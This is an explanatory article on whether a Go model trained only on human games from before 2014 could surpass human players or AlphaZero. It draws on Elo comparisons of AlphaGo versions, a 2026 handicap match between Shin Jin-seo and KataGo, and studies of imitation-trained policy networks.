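# Can a model trained only on human Go games play better than the humans, and what limits it?

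## What exactly is being asked?

For decades, the board game Go was the standard example of a game that computers played badly. The programs that changed this learn from games instead of following a programmer's rules of thumb. In imitation learning, a program studies positions from human games and learns to predict the move the human player made. A program can also play against itself and learn from the results. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind presented in 2017, started with just the rules, learned only by playing itself, and became far stronger than any human. How strong a program can get on human games alone is much less settled.

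Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel raised the matter in the spring of 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long interest in AI. Could you train a large language model, he asked another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, on Go games from before 2014 and have it beat AlphaZero? He meant the question rhetorically and thought the answer was plainly no. (The exchange belongs to about May of that year. Gietelink Oldenziel had opened the discussion by remarking that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a year old, and a note he added to his post responds to an interview with the researcher Daniel Murfet in episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024), which appeared on 7 May.)

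The wider disagreement was about whether language models would reach general intelligence if companies kept making them larger and training them on more text. Gietelink Oldenziel doubted it. Nesov thought that a modest amount of further growth might be enough to produce chatbots that do whole jobs almost on their own. Go was a useful test case because people knew both how strong the human games were and that much stronger play was possible.

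Gietelink Oldenziel argued that a model does what its training rewards. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, that is trained repeatedly on the same human games will get better at reproducing human play, which is much weaker than AlphaZero's. He allowed that some ability might emerge that made the model slightly better than "Go-Magnus", his name for a Go counterpart of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but he would be surprised if the gains went on without limit.

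Nesov considered a somewhat different question, which was how well a model could play if it had many more human games to learn from. He wrote that there may just be too few human Go games, which would be a limitation particular to Go rather than to imitation in general. If many more games could somehow be drawn from the same population of players, all different and none better than the existing ones, he expected that a model trained on them would need only a small amount of extra training to play superhuman Go. His reason was that a trained model is less like a copy of one player than a store of everything the players know. With enough games, the model would contain what each player knows, and the extra training could get it to use all of that knowledge together.

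### The game and its ranks

Black and White take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. Stones never move, but a player can capture an enemy stone, or a connected group of them, by occupying every empty point next to it, and then takes it off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Moving first gives Black an advantage, so in an even game White gets a few points in compensation.

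Go is quick to learn, but it is hard to see what follows from a move. A player typically has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns by the usual estimate, though many run past 200. Looking four moves ahead means considering about 3.9 billion sequences, compared with about 1.5 million in chess, where a player has about 35 legal moves at each turn. Eric Jang, who spent part of a sabbatical rebuilding DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people had long understood Go to be intractable for search.

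The second problem, which faster computers do not remove, is judging the position a program reaches after looking ahead. A chess program can get a rough answer by counting pieces. Counting stones is less reliable in Go, because a large group may be effectively dead while it is still on the board, and a lone stone that seems to do nothing may decide a fight fifty moves later. A program also can't rely on having seen a position before, because there are far too many possible positions. As Facebook AI (2019) noted in a post on Go research, a good program has to generalise to situations it has not seen.

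Go players measure strength in ranks. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve, then move up through the amateur dan ranks from 1 to 7. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. An amateur 3 dan is a good club player, but a professional 3 dan would beat them almost every time. Ranks also differ between countries and between online servers. Some servers give amateurs ranks as high as 9 dan, so a program ranked 9 dan on a server isn't necessarily as strong as a 9-dan professional.

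When two Go players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. One amateur rank is worth about one stone, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the games. Professional ranks are much closer together, at perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone each, and the whole range from 1 to 9 dan spans no more than two or three stones. Since 9 dan is the highest rank, the best players in the world are noticeably stronger than an ordinary 9 dan.

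### How a program chooses a move

A policy network takes a board position and gives a probability to each legal move. To train one on human games, the programmer shows it a position from a game record and adjusts the network to make the move the player chose slightly more probable. After millions of positions, the probabilities roughly match how often people choose each move in positions of that kind. The network can then play by always taking its most probable move or by drawing moves at random in proportion to their probabilities.

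A language model trained on Go records also works as a policy network. It receives the game as a string of moves and gives a probability for each possible next move, though it has to reconstruct the position from the moves that led there. Gietelink Oldenziel's question concerns a model trained on a large number of Go games, not a general chatbot asked to play. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (January 2026) put the general language models of that time far below beginner level at Go and treated the game as a field with little training text.

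A policy network does not look ahead, yet its moves can still serve a plan. *Planning in LLMs*, an essay comparing language models with AlphaGo, explains this with Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to climb the hill on its right. To gather enough speed, it must first back up the slope on its left. A model that considers only the next step would drive right and get stuck, but a model that copies an expert goes left first, without planning, because the expert does. Similarly, a Go network that copies strong players learns moves whose purpose becomes clear much later in the game.

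A value network also takes a board position, but it estimates who will win. It learns from finished games in which the programmer has labelled every position with the game's winner. Human games can supply these labels just as well as other games can.

Search means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. Go programs mostly do it by Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. The program follows one line of play from the current position, preferring moves that the policy network rates as likely and moves that have turned out well so far. At the end of the line, the value network estimates who is winning. Coulom's original version had no such network and finished the game with random moves instead. The program adds this estimate to a running average for every move along the line, then returns to the current position and tries again. After hundreds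 or thousands of rounds, it plays the move it has explored most. The policy network saves the program from considering all 250 moves, and the value network saves it from following each line to the end of the game.

In self-play, a program produces its own training games by playing both sides. AlphaZero combined self-play with search and used no human games. Its network learned to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game, and the improved network then guided the search in the next batch of games.

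### Why the games stop in 2014

The date in the question ensures that the training data reflects human play, because in 2014 a top player could not have learned much from any program. Zen had beaten Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, in 2012, but with a four-stone head start. In 2014 another leading program, Crazy Stone, lost an even match to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan, after winning the first game. AlphaGo then beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, in May 2017.

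Human Go changed after that. Professionals took up openings that programs had discovered, and once strong programs were freely available, ordinary players began to check their games with them. Some people also cheat online by playing a program's moves under their own name. In 2019, Facebook AI quoted a remark that the level of play had risen significantly in Korea and worldwide. A model trained on games from 2020 is therefore learning partly, if indirectly, from self-play. If it were stronger than Lee Sedol was in 2014, nobody could tell how much of that strength came from people.

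The question requires a human-only model, meaning one whose training data contain no games or evaluations produced by a strong program. A training-data cut-off in early 2015 would do nearly as well, because the programs that played on servers before then were too weak to teach the best humans anything. The AlphaGo policy network that learned from human games would qualify by itself, but the complete program that beat Lee Sedol would not, because its value network had learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself.

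### Stronger than whom, and with what help?

"Better than the humans" can mean at least three things, and the answer may well differ between them.

The easiest standard is to play better than the average player in the training data. That player may be a mid-ranked amateur if the games come from a popular server, but is close to the top of human play if the games are professional. A model that imitates poorly can fall short of even this standard, because it can be weaker than every player in the data.

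A harder standard is to beat the best player in the data. Researchers call it transcendence when a model outperforms every source of its training data. A model can do this without being superhuman. For example, a network that trains on the games of club players and then beats all of them has achieved transcendence, but it may still lose to any professional. The two claims are equivalent only when the data include the world's best players. The humans' thinking time also matters. A network picks its move in a fraction of a second, and beating a professional who has ten seconds per move is easier than beating the same professional in a title match with hours to think.

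The third bar is AlphaZero's strength, which doesn't depend on the model's training data. It makes sense to read "beat" here as scoring even or better over many games. A single win could be luck, and a weaker player can sometimes beat a stronger one repeatedly by exploiting one particular weakness.

By these bars, the two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. Gietelink Oldenziel conceded that a human-only model might play slightly better than the best human, but ruled out AlphaZero's level. Nesov predicted superhuman play, which also means passing the best human, but did not say that his model would beat AlphaZero. They differed on how far past the best human such a model could go, and on whether more games of the same quality would take it further. Nesov's claim also depends on a collection of games that does not exist, so a poor result with the existing records would not refute it.

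The question also depends on whether the model may search. AlphaZero searches when it plays, and human players read out variations before they place a stone. A policy network that simply plays its most probable move does not search. Comparing such a network with AlphaZero therefore tests two differences at once, the source of the training games and the use of search. To remove the second difference, one can either give the human-trained network a search of its own or compare the two networks with search switched off. Adding search keeps the program human-only if its value network also learned from human games, because search adds computation and the rules of Go but no outside games. A result for a network without search is little guide to how the same network would play with it, or vice versa.

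Nesov did not say what his "cheap tuning" would involve. If it meant extra training on the best of the human games, the model would still have learned only from human games. Letting the model play a few thousand games against itself and rewarding the wins might take just as little compute, but that is self-play, so a superhuman result would no longer show what a model can learn from human games alone.

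## How large is the gap between human players and self-taught programs?

Dan ranks stop at 9, so comparing the best humans with a program that beats all of them takes a scale with no top. Go programmers use the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo worked out for chess. A single rating means little. What matters is the difference D between two players' ratings, because it gives the stronger player's expected score, the share of games that player should win over a long match:

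expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two equal players have D = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a player who is 800 points ahead should win about 100 games for each loss.

### Programs and people on one scale

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rated several versions of AlphaGo by having them play one another at five seconds a move. The strongest was AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, which learned only from games against itself and reached a rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master, which had much the same design but also learned from human games, reached 4,858.

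The two programs' ratings differ by 327 points, which gives Zero an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−327/400)), or about 87%. They played 100 games under a two-hour time limit, and Zero won 89 to 11. Luck alone moves a 100-game result by three or four games either way, so this result is consistent with the prediction, even though the ratings came from much faster games.

The earlier versions were a long way behind. (TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks, and GPUs are graphics processors.)

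| Program | Rating | Hardware in the tournament | Public record against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | none |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | 60–0 online against top professionals, January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 |

Based on these figures, AlphaGo Lee, which beat one of the greatest players in history, would win about one game in 4,000 against AlphaGo Zero.

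A public list computes Elo ratings for human professionals from game results. It has Lee Sedol at 3,572 in December 2013, just before the cut-off in Gietelink Oldenziel's question, Kim Jiseok at 3,591 in March 2014, and Park Junghwan, one of the best players of the time, at 3,645 that April. If this scale matches the one used for AlphaGo Zero, the program was about 1,500 to 1,600 points above the best human, who would win roughly one game in 7,000 against it.

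The LessWrong exchange used much lower figures, "2800" for humans and "3200+" for AlphaZero. These may be chess ratings, since the best chess players are rated about 2,800. Both look too low for Go. Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional far from the top of the world rankings, was rated 2,908 when DeepMind submitted the first AlphaGo paper.

The gap between the two figures is also too small. If both were too low by the same amount, the error would not matter here. If AlphaZero were only 400 points ahead, the best human would win one game in eleven against it, and a model slightly stronger than the best human would be fairly close to AlphaZero's strength. If the true gap is 1,500 points, a model trained only on human games could be 500 points stronger than any human and still lose to AlphaZero about 300 times for each win.

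AlphaZero did not play in the tournament that produced these ratings. DeepMind matched it separately against AlphaGo Zero, and it won 60 of 100 games and lost 40, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. But that version of AlphaGo Zero had trained for three days, while the one rated 5,185 was a larger network that had trained for about forty days. AlphaZero's exact rating is therefore unclear, but it was near those of the strongest AlphaGo programs, so 5,185 will serve as a stand-in.

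### How far to trust the 1,500 points

AlphaGo Zero never played a person in public, so its lead over human players is estimated by adding the gap between people and early AlphaGo versions to the gaps between those versions and their successors. This sum is correct only if gains against one opponent carry over equally to others, which may not be true. A program that trains against itself may become especially good at beating programs like itself. If a new version beats the old one three times in four, the Elo formula rates it about 200 points higher, but its improvement against human professionals might be much smaller.

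DeepMind knew of this problem and included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when it calculated the ratings, because otherwise AlphaGo's would have come out unrealistically high. With that correction, the lower part of the scale agrees well with the match results. AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 is 145 points above the 3,594 that the professional list gives Lee Sedol for November 2015, which predicts three or four wins in five games, and the program won four. AlphaGo Fan's lead of 236 points over Fan Hui predicts four wins in five, and the program won all five. This is a weak check, though, because the two matches helped set the ratings and total only ten games.

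For the strongest programs, the main evidence from play against people is AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins. A perfect record shows that the gap isn't small, but not how large it is. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of about 500 points, would win 60 in a row nearly one time in twenty. A player with a 1,200-point lead, which the ratings imply Master had over the best humans, would do so almost every time. Adding Zero's 327-point lead over Master to the lower figure gives a cautious estimate that Zero is a little over 800 points ahead of the best humans, compared with the 1,500 or more that the ratings give directly.

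Ratings also depend on how much computation each side gets. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) ran one version of AlphaGo on a single machine with 8 GPUs and another across many machines with 176. The larger system won 77% of the games between them, a rating difference of about 210 points from hardware alone. AlphaGo Zero's network rated just 3,055 when it played without search. Thinking time also affects how well people play, and professionals earn their ratings mostly in slow games.

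Human ratings also depend on an arbitrary zero point. An early version of the professional list rated Iyama Yuta, Japan's leading player, at 2,472, while the present version gives him 3,433 for games as far back as 2009. The number rose by almost a thousand because the list had moved its zero, which any Elo list can do because the formula uses only differences between ratings. A human rating and a program rating can therefore be compared only if the two scales have been linked, and for AlphaGo the links were those few games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

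Comparing players across years is also unreliable. Shin Jin-seo, the present world number one, was rated 3,871 in July 2025, more than 200 points above Park Junghwan in 2014. Rémi Coulom, who runs the rating list and introduced Monte Carlo tree search, has cautioned against treating such differences as progress. His statistical model assumes that players on average do not improve, and it starts newcomers near 2,000. The database also holds many more recent games than old ones. If it now covers more weak players, that alone could push up the top player's rating.

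### Two stones in Seoul

A handicap match avoids much of this, because it lets a person and a program play games that either of them might lose. Games without a handicap reveal little about the size of a gap once one side wins nearly all of them. The single-machine AlphaGo of 2016 won 494 of 495 such games against other programs, so little could be learned from them about how much better it was than any particular one. Silver and colleagues could see differences between its opponents when it gave them four stones. It then won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

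In July 2026, organisers in Seoul marked the tenth anniversary of Lee Sedol's match by having Shin Jin-seo play three handicap games against KataGo. KataGo, a free program by the American computer scientist David Wu, is among the strongest in the world. Wu built it on the methods of AlphaZero. Shin took a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points by the kind of evaluation KataGo uses.

In *go lives*, the game designer Frank Lantz calls two stones only a slight advantage, roughly equal to one extra move at the start. Shin explained the choice of two stones before the match, saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" but that three stones would make him the favourite, as the Korean journalist Son Min-ho reported. He planned to avoid fights and protect the 18 points until the end.

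In the first game, on 17 July, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin thought the move might have lost the program about a point, but it made a month of his preparation useless. He held on to some of his lead into the middle of the game. Then, with his 103rd move, he tried to split two groups of white stones, and the estimated odds turned against him for the first time. KataGo captured five of his stones in the lower right. Shin resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind, with nearly two hours left on his clock.

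Two days later he won by 4.5 points after 290 moves. He steered the opening into a very long standard corner sequence and played more than 50 moves of it without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board before KataGo could complicate the position. He also dropped his plan to avoid fights. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, he cut a large white group in two during the middle game, but only after checking that he had enough time to work out the fight. The third game, on 21 July, was his most comfortable. The Korea Times (2026) reported that he won by 11.5 points in 221 moves and that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

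The time limits favoured Shin. He had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a model first sold to home users in 2020, in a system assembled by the Go server Tygem, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* (2026). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, adds that the program had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. KataGo therefore had at most about 48 minutes of computation over the 290 moves of the second game, while Shin used hours. But 20 seconds was reportedly enough for it to examine 26,000 variations. A larger machine or a slower game would presumably have made it somewhat stronger, though nobody tested how much.

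The final margins measure the gap more directly than the 2–1 result. Shin began each game about 18 points ahead. He was 28.8 points behind when he resigned the first, so KataGo had gained about 47 points on him during play. It gained about 14 in the second game and about 7 in the third. By that count, he would have lost all three games without the handicap stones, two of them by margins common between human professionals. The count is rough because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to keep the position simple, and a player who is far behind takes risks that make the loss larger. Shin remarked that KataGo does not gamble when behind, which is part of what made his lead easier to defend.

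Three games is also a small sample. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would still win such a series about one time in five. Shin said afterwards that he wasn't confident he could beat KataGo consistently on two stones. Before the series, he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice at that handicap, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. KataGo had generally dominated professionals who took two stones, as Kyunghyang Shinmun noted, and had often won when it gave them three or four. So two stones is probably near the lower end of what the world's best player needs.

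Silver and colleagues put one amateur dan rank on KGS, a popular Go server, at about 230 Elo points. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, so a gap of 1,500 points would be six or seven stones. This is close to the six stones that some analysts thought a top professional might need, but it is hard to reconcile with Shin's result.

But a stone is worth more Elo points between strong players than between weak ones. Two amateurs may each waste 20 points several times in a game, so an 18-point head start has little effect on who wins. It nearly always decides the game when both players rarely waste that much. The broadcast of the Seoul match gave Shin about a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game, an estimate that assumes a much more accurate player than any human. That chance corresponds to a lead of about 800 Elo points, or 400 per stone. At that rate, 1,500 Elo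 points would be a little under four stones. Humans fall somewhere between the amateur rate and this one, so the conversion is inexact, but it removes most of the apparent conflict. A gap of three or four stones would look modest to an amateur but would still leave the professional with almost no chance in an even game.

### Were the professionals of 2013 further behind?

Shin had trained with strong programs for ten years, which no professional had done in 2013. Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the match, thought this training had made the difference. He told The Korea Times that even three stones would have been hard without it. If he is right, a model trained only on games from before 2014 learns from players who were at least three stones weaker than today's programs. This is one expert's judgement, and it can't be tested against players as they were in 2013.

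The game records survive, however, and a strong program can grade the moves. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues did this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) for more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, a program estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the drop in that chance from the program's move to the player's, the better the player's move. The calculation involved 58 billion simulated continuations.

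Because its standard is fixed, this method can show a general improvement that a rating list would miss, since everyone's opponents improve at the same rate. The quality of professional moves hardly changed from 1950 until the mid-2010s, then rose clearly once programs had overtaken people. The team also searched for moves that had not appeared in any earlier recorded game. After AlphaGo, professionals played such moves more often, and the new moves tended to be better.

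By the program's measure, the typical professional move came very little closer to best play over those 65 years, even though professionals studied one another's games intensively and the number of strong players in China and Korea grew enormously. The measure may miss some improvement, since a move that sets a human opponent difficult problems can be a good practical choice even if the program rates it lower. It would be surprising, though, if the measure had missed several decades of steady progress for this reason and then started to detect it in 2016.

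The rise after 2016 may mostly reflect memorised openings. A professional can memorise the program's answer to a common corner position and score perfectly for the first few dozen moves without understanding the game any better. Some evidence supports this explanation. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues examined 749,190 professional moves from the years around the arrival of strong public programs and found the largest gains early in the game. In his second game in Seoul, Shin Jin-seo secured his lead with a long corner sequence that professionals had learned from AlphaGo.

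Memory doesn't explain everything, however. Choi and colleagues also found that players made fewer and smaller errors. In the third game, Shin spent two minutes and 25 seconds on his first move and deliberately chose one that led away from the lines he had studied, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*. He expected to be less prepared than KataGo for the resulting positions, but he liked his position after the opening and went on to his largest win of the series.

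It makes little difference for a human-only model which explanation is right, because its training games come from the flat part of the record, before professionals had learned openings or anything else from the programs. If Shin needed about two stones in 2026 with that help, the best players of 2013 would have needed more. Park's three stones, or somewhat more, is a reasonable guess.

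## How strong are networks that only copy human moves?

Networks trained to copy human moves have been weaker than the best professionals of 2013, at least when they play the move they predict without looking ahead. The best-documented early networks reached the level of a good club player, although they had copied much stronger players.

### From 5 kyu to 3 dan

Programs could predict human moves long before they could play well by choosing the moves they predicted. By 2013 the best predictor guessed about 41% of strong amateurs' moves correctly, but its developers did not consider it a strong player. Go players rated an earlier predictor at 10 to 15 kyu. Other predictors lost to GNU Go, a free program that a decent club player could beat.

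Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, got much better play from an eight-layer neural network. They trained one copy on 81,000 professional games and another on 86,000 games between high-ranked players on the KGS server. On games held back for testing, the first predicted 41.1% of the moves and the second 44.4%. That was only a few points better than earlier work, yet both networks won at least 85% of their games against GNU Go. They also won 12% to 14% of their games against Fuego, a stronger program that used Monte Carlo tree search. From the approximate ranks of those two programs, Clark and Storkey estimated that their networks played at about 4 or 5 kyu. People usually need years of study to reach that rank, which is still far below professional level.

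In the same month, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported a twelve-layer network that predicted 55.2% of moves in KGS games. Aja Huang, a co-author and amateur 6 dan, predicted 52% on a sample of positions, give or take six points. The network also received the rank of the player it was imitating, which the team set to the maximum, 9 dan, when it played. It beat GNU Go in 97% of games. Against Pachi, a leading free program that held a 2-dan rank on KGS, it won 47% of games when Pachi simulated 10,000 games before each move. When Pachi simulated 100,000, the network won only 11%, even though it predicted strong players' moves about as well as a 6 dan.

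These estimates all come from games against other programs. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu put their networks on the KGS server, where people could play them and the server ranked them as usual. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) reports that their first network, darkforest, learned from KGS games and held a rank of 1 kyu to 1 dan. Its successor, darkfores1, learned from about 75,000 professional games and had to predict the next three moves instead of one, although it still played only the first. It became a strong 2 dan. Further tuning produced darkfores2, which held a stable 3-dan rank and once beat a 6-dan player three times in a row. It also won 72.6% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 simulations.

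That 3-dan rank is the best early measurement, because it comes from games against people. But it doesn't quite measure pure copying, since Tian and Zhu added a small search module to handle ladders, which the networks sometimes misread. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board until the group reaches the edge and dies. Even with the module, darkfores2 was far weaker than the professionals whose games it had learned from.

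### AlphaGo's human-trained network

AlphaGo's policy network learned from a narrower and stronger group of amateurs than a typical server would supply. Silver and colleagues took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by KGS players ranked 6 to 9 dan. Just over a third of the games were handicap games. They kept a million positions for testing and trained on the rest for about three weeks, using 50 GPUs. The most accurate version predicted 57.0% of the test moves. AlphaGo used a slightly smaller and faster version in its matches, which predicted 55.4%.

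The policy network had an Elo rating of 1,517 without a value network or search. On the same scale, Pachi, which had reached 2 dan on KGS, rated 1,298, and Crazy Stone, which had reached 6 dan, rated 1,929. Interpolating linearly between those two programs puts the network between 3 and 4 dan. The weakest players in its training data were 6 dan, so the network was weaker than the players it copied. It was also about 1,400 points below Fan Hui, the European champion.

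The placing is rough. If the ratings were a good summary of the network's strength, they would predict its results against each program reasonably well. For some opponents they do not:

| Opponent | Highest KGS rank | Rating | Network's wins, as the ratings predict | Network's actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 6 dan | 1,929 | 9% | 8% |
| Zen | 6 dan | 1,888 | 11% | 100% (very few games) |
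| Pachi | 2 dan | 1,298 | 78% | 55% |
| Fuego | none given | 1,148 | 89% | 65% |
| GNU Go | 5 kyu | 431 | over 99% | 99% |

The Zen result is the strangest, but its margin of error ran from 65% to 100%, so there can only have been a handful of games. The Pachi result is a bigger problem, because a 55% score implies a lead of about 35 rating points, not 219, and would put the network barely above 2 dan. Pachi may have been weaker here than in the earlier experiments, since every program had at most five seconds a move. That might help explain why Maddison and colleagues' network, which predicted moves almost equally well, had won only 11% of its games against Pachi.

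The KGS ranks are also uncertain, because each is the highest the program ever reached on the server, possibly with a different version or better hardware. The network seems to be between 2 and 4 dan, which agrees with the 3 dan that darkfores2 earned against people. This estimate would have to be very wrong for the network to be as strong as the players whose moves it copied. A 6-dan player should win about half of their games against a 6-dan program, but the network won one in twelve against Crazy Stone.

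### Does better prediction mean better play?

One way to improve a network that plays worse than the humans it copies is to make it copy them more accurately. This worked very well within a single family of networks. Silver and colleagues trained versions of the policy network that differed only in width, the number of features each layer could compute, and had them play the match version without search. The narrowest predicted 54.6% of moves and won 36% of its games, while the widest predicted 55.9% and won 67%.

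This is a gain of about 220 Elo points, or roughly one amateur rank, from a 1.3 percentage point increase in accuracy. Each player makes about a hundred moves in a game, so the wider network matched the human choice only once or twice more per game, but one move can decide a game of Go. Maddison and colleagues saw the same pattern over a wider range of accuracy when they varied the size and depth of their network. Their smallest version predicted 37.5% of moves and beat GNU Go in 3% of games. The win rate was 62% at 48.0% accuracy and 84% at 51.2%.

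Accuracy is a much poorer guide to playing strength when the networks are not from the same family. Clark and Storkey also tested a small network that beat GNU Go about 70% of the time. It predicted 36.8% of professional moves, slightly less than the smallest network of Maddison and colleagues managed on KGS games. The two networks learned from different games, but a more likely explanation is that Clark and Storkey deliberately left the previous moves out of the input. Players often answer close to the last stone, so a network given that stone's location can predict many moves correctly without learning much about the position, which raises its accuracy but not its playing strength.

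A network's accuracy at predicting human moves is only a rough guide to its playing strength. Silver and colleagues raised the accuracy of AlphaGo's widest network from 55.9% to 57.0% by averaging its answers over all eight rotations and reflections of each position, but its win rate rose only from 67% to 69%. The clearest case is Aja Huang, who predicted no more moves correctly than the network did but was a much stronger player. A move-matching score counts every move equally, whether it is a routine reply or the one move that saves a large group. Tian and Zhu made this point after their fast predictor, which was slightly more accurate than Pachi's hand-written rules, did worse than those rules inside a search.

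### KataGo's human model

AlphaGo's successors stopped using human games, and for several years few people tried to improve on these networks. In July 2024, the KataGo project released a new one, usually called the HumanSL model (SL for supervised learning). Users can set it to imitate players of a chosen rank, or professionals of a chosen year as far back as 1800.

To imitate a 3-dan player, for example, the user runs the model on the current position without search and picks a move at random according to the model's probabilities. According to KataGo's *Analysis Engine* documentation, this method should match the strength of real players up to "mid-high dan level". Above that level, the model starts to fall short without some search. The release notes for KataGo version 1.15.0 compare its predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading", where reading means working out variations.

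At the lower ranks too, even a few rounds of search make the model stronger than the rank it is set to imitate, because the search solves tactical problems that players of that rank would miss. A lower temperature, which makes the network choose the move it rates most likely more often, can also strengthen it. These are the developers' descriptions, not results of a rating match, so "mid-high dan" can't be turned into an exact number. That level may be only a small advance on older networks trained on KGS or professional games. In the release discussion on the Online Go Server forum, *KataGo v1.15.x*, the developer recalled that those networks had reached 4 or 5 dan on KGS without search.

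The model's accuracy hasn't improved much over older networks either. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested it on between 13,000 and 20,000 moves from each of several groups. It predicted 52.3% of moves by KGS players of 5 to 6 dan, 53.5% by those of 7 dan and above, 52.1% by professionals in 2014 and 2015, and 55.5% by professionals in 2025. AlphaGo's network predicted 57.0% a decade earlier. The two tests used different positions, so the results don't establish that the older network was better, but ten years of progress in network design seem to have added little accuracy.

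Carlson also found some support for the "first instinct" description by using a small additional network to adjust the model's predictions, with or without the results of a short KataGo search. Including the search results improved predictions of professionals' moves by about 2%, on a measure of how much probability the network gives to the move the player chose, but made no measurable difference for amateurs. Carlson searched the professional positions more thoroughly, which may explain part of the gap, but the result is what one would expect if the strongest players' moves depend more on reading ahead that the model cannot reproduce without search.

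KataGo's human-trained model is not a fair test of what human games alone can teach, because it has learned indirectly from strong programs. The project's *Extra Networks* page describes it as a supervised network trained on human games, and none of the project's descriptions mentions self-play data, but many of the human games are recent. When set to imitate professionals of different years, the model changes sharply around 2017 and 2018 in how often it invades a corner early at the 3-3 point, a habit professionals took up after AlphaGo. The documentation also warns that some of the training games may come from people who were cheating with a program.

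This contamination should make the model stronger, if it has any effect on strength, so it can't explain why the model falls short of top players. The usual set-up is a more serious problem for measuring how well copying works. KataGo normally runs the human model alongside its main network, which learned from self-play and does the searching. A strong result from that combination would be very little evidence of what a network can learn from human games alone.

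More recent work has often used human games for other purposes. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) takes its positions from strong amateurs' KGS games up to 2015, which is almost exactly the data needed to answer Gietelink Oldenziel's question. But its model learns to choose the move KataGo prefers in each position, not the one the human played. A much cleaner test would be to train a modern network only on games from that period and then rate it without search, but nobody seems to have published one.

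The same experiment gives an idea of how good the amateurs' moves were. In middle-game positions where the outcome was still open, they chose KataGo's preferred move 39.5% of the time, so a network that copied them perfectly would match KataGo at the same rate. KataGo's self-taught network, playing without search, chose that move 74.0% of the time, partly because the network guides the search that picks it.

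Choosing moves without search does not fully explain why the human-trained networks are weak. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website on attacks against KataGo, one of KataGo's self-taught networks plays at the level of a top-100 European player without search. AlphaGo Zero's network, rated 3,055 without search, was about 1,500 points above AlphaGo's human-trained one, but it also had a newer design, so the gap is not due entirely to the training games.

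The easiest of the three bars is beating the average player in the training data, and whether one-step copying has met it depends on who those players were. AlphaGo's human-trained network did not meet it, since even the weakest players in its training data were 6 dan, and darkfores2 fell even further short of the professionals it was trained on. KataGo's human model does meet it, because its training games include players of every rank and a user can set it to imitate one of the better ones. No one-step copy has been shown to beat the best Go players in its training data, and AlphaZero's level is much further out of reach.

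## Why does predicting human moves hold play near the human level?

Larger networks and more games would narrow the gap between these models and the players they learned from. Those changes alone would not make a model stronger than the players, because training scores it on how well it predicts people's moves, whether or not those moves were good.

### What the training rewards

Let p(a|s) be the share of human players who would choose move a in position s, and let q(a|s) be the probability the network gives that move. For each training position, the programmer charges the network the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's actual move. A network that gave the move 100% pays nothing. One that gave it 50% pays 0.69, and one that gave it 1% pays 4.6. Training adjusts the network to lower its average charge, which researchers call the cross-entropy loss. In any one position,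 the average charge splits into two terms:

−Σ p(a|s) log q(a|s) = −Σ p(a|s) log p(a|s) + Σ p(a|s) log [p(a|s) / q(a|s)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of human play, which is larger when people's choices vary more. No network can reduce this term, but a network can reduce the second, which is the divergence between human play and the network's predictions. The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the network gives every move the probability that people play it.

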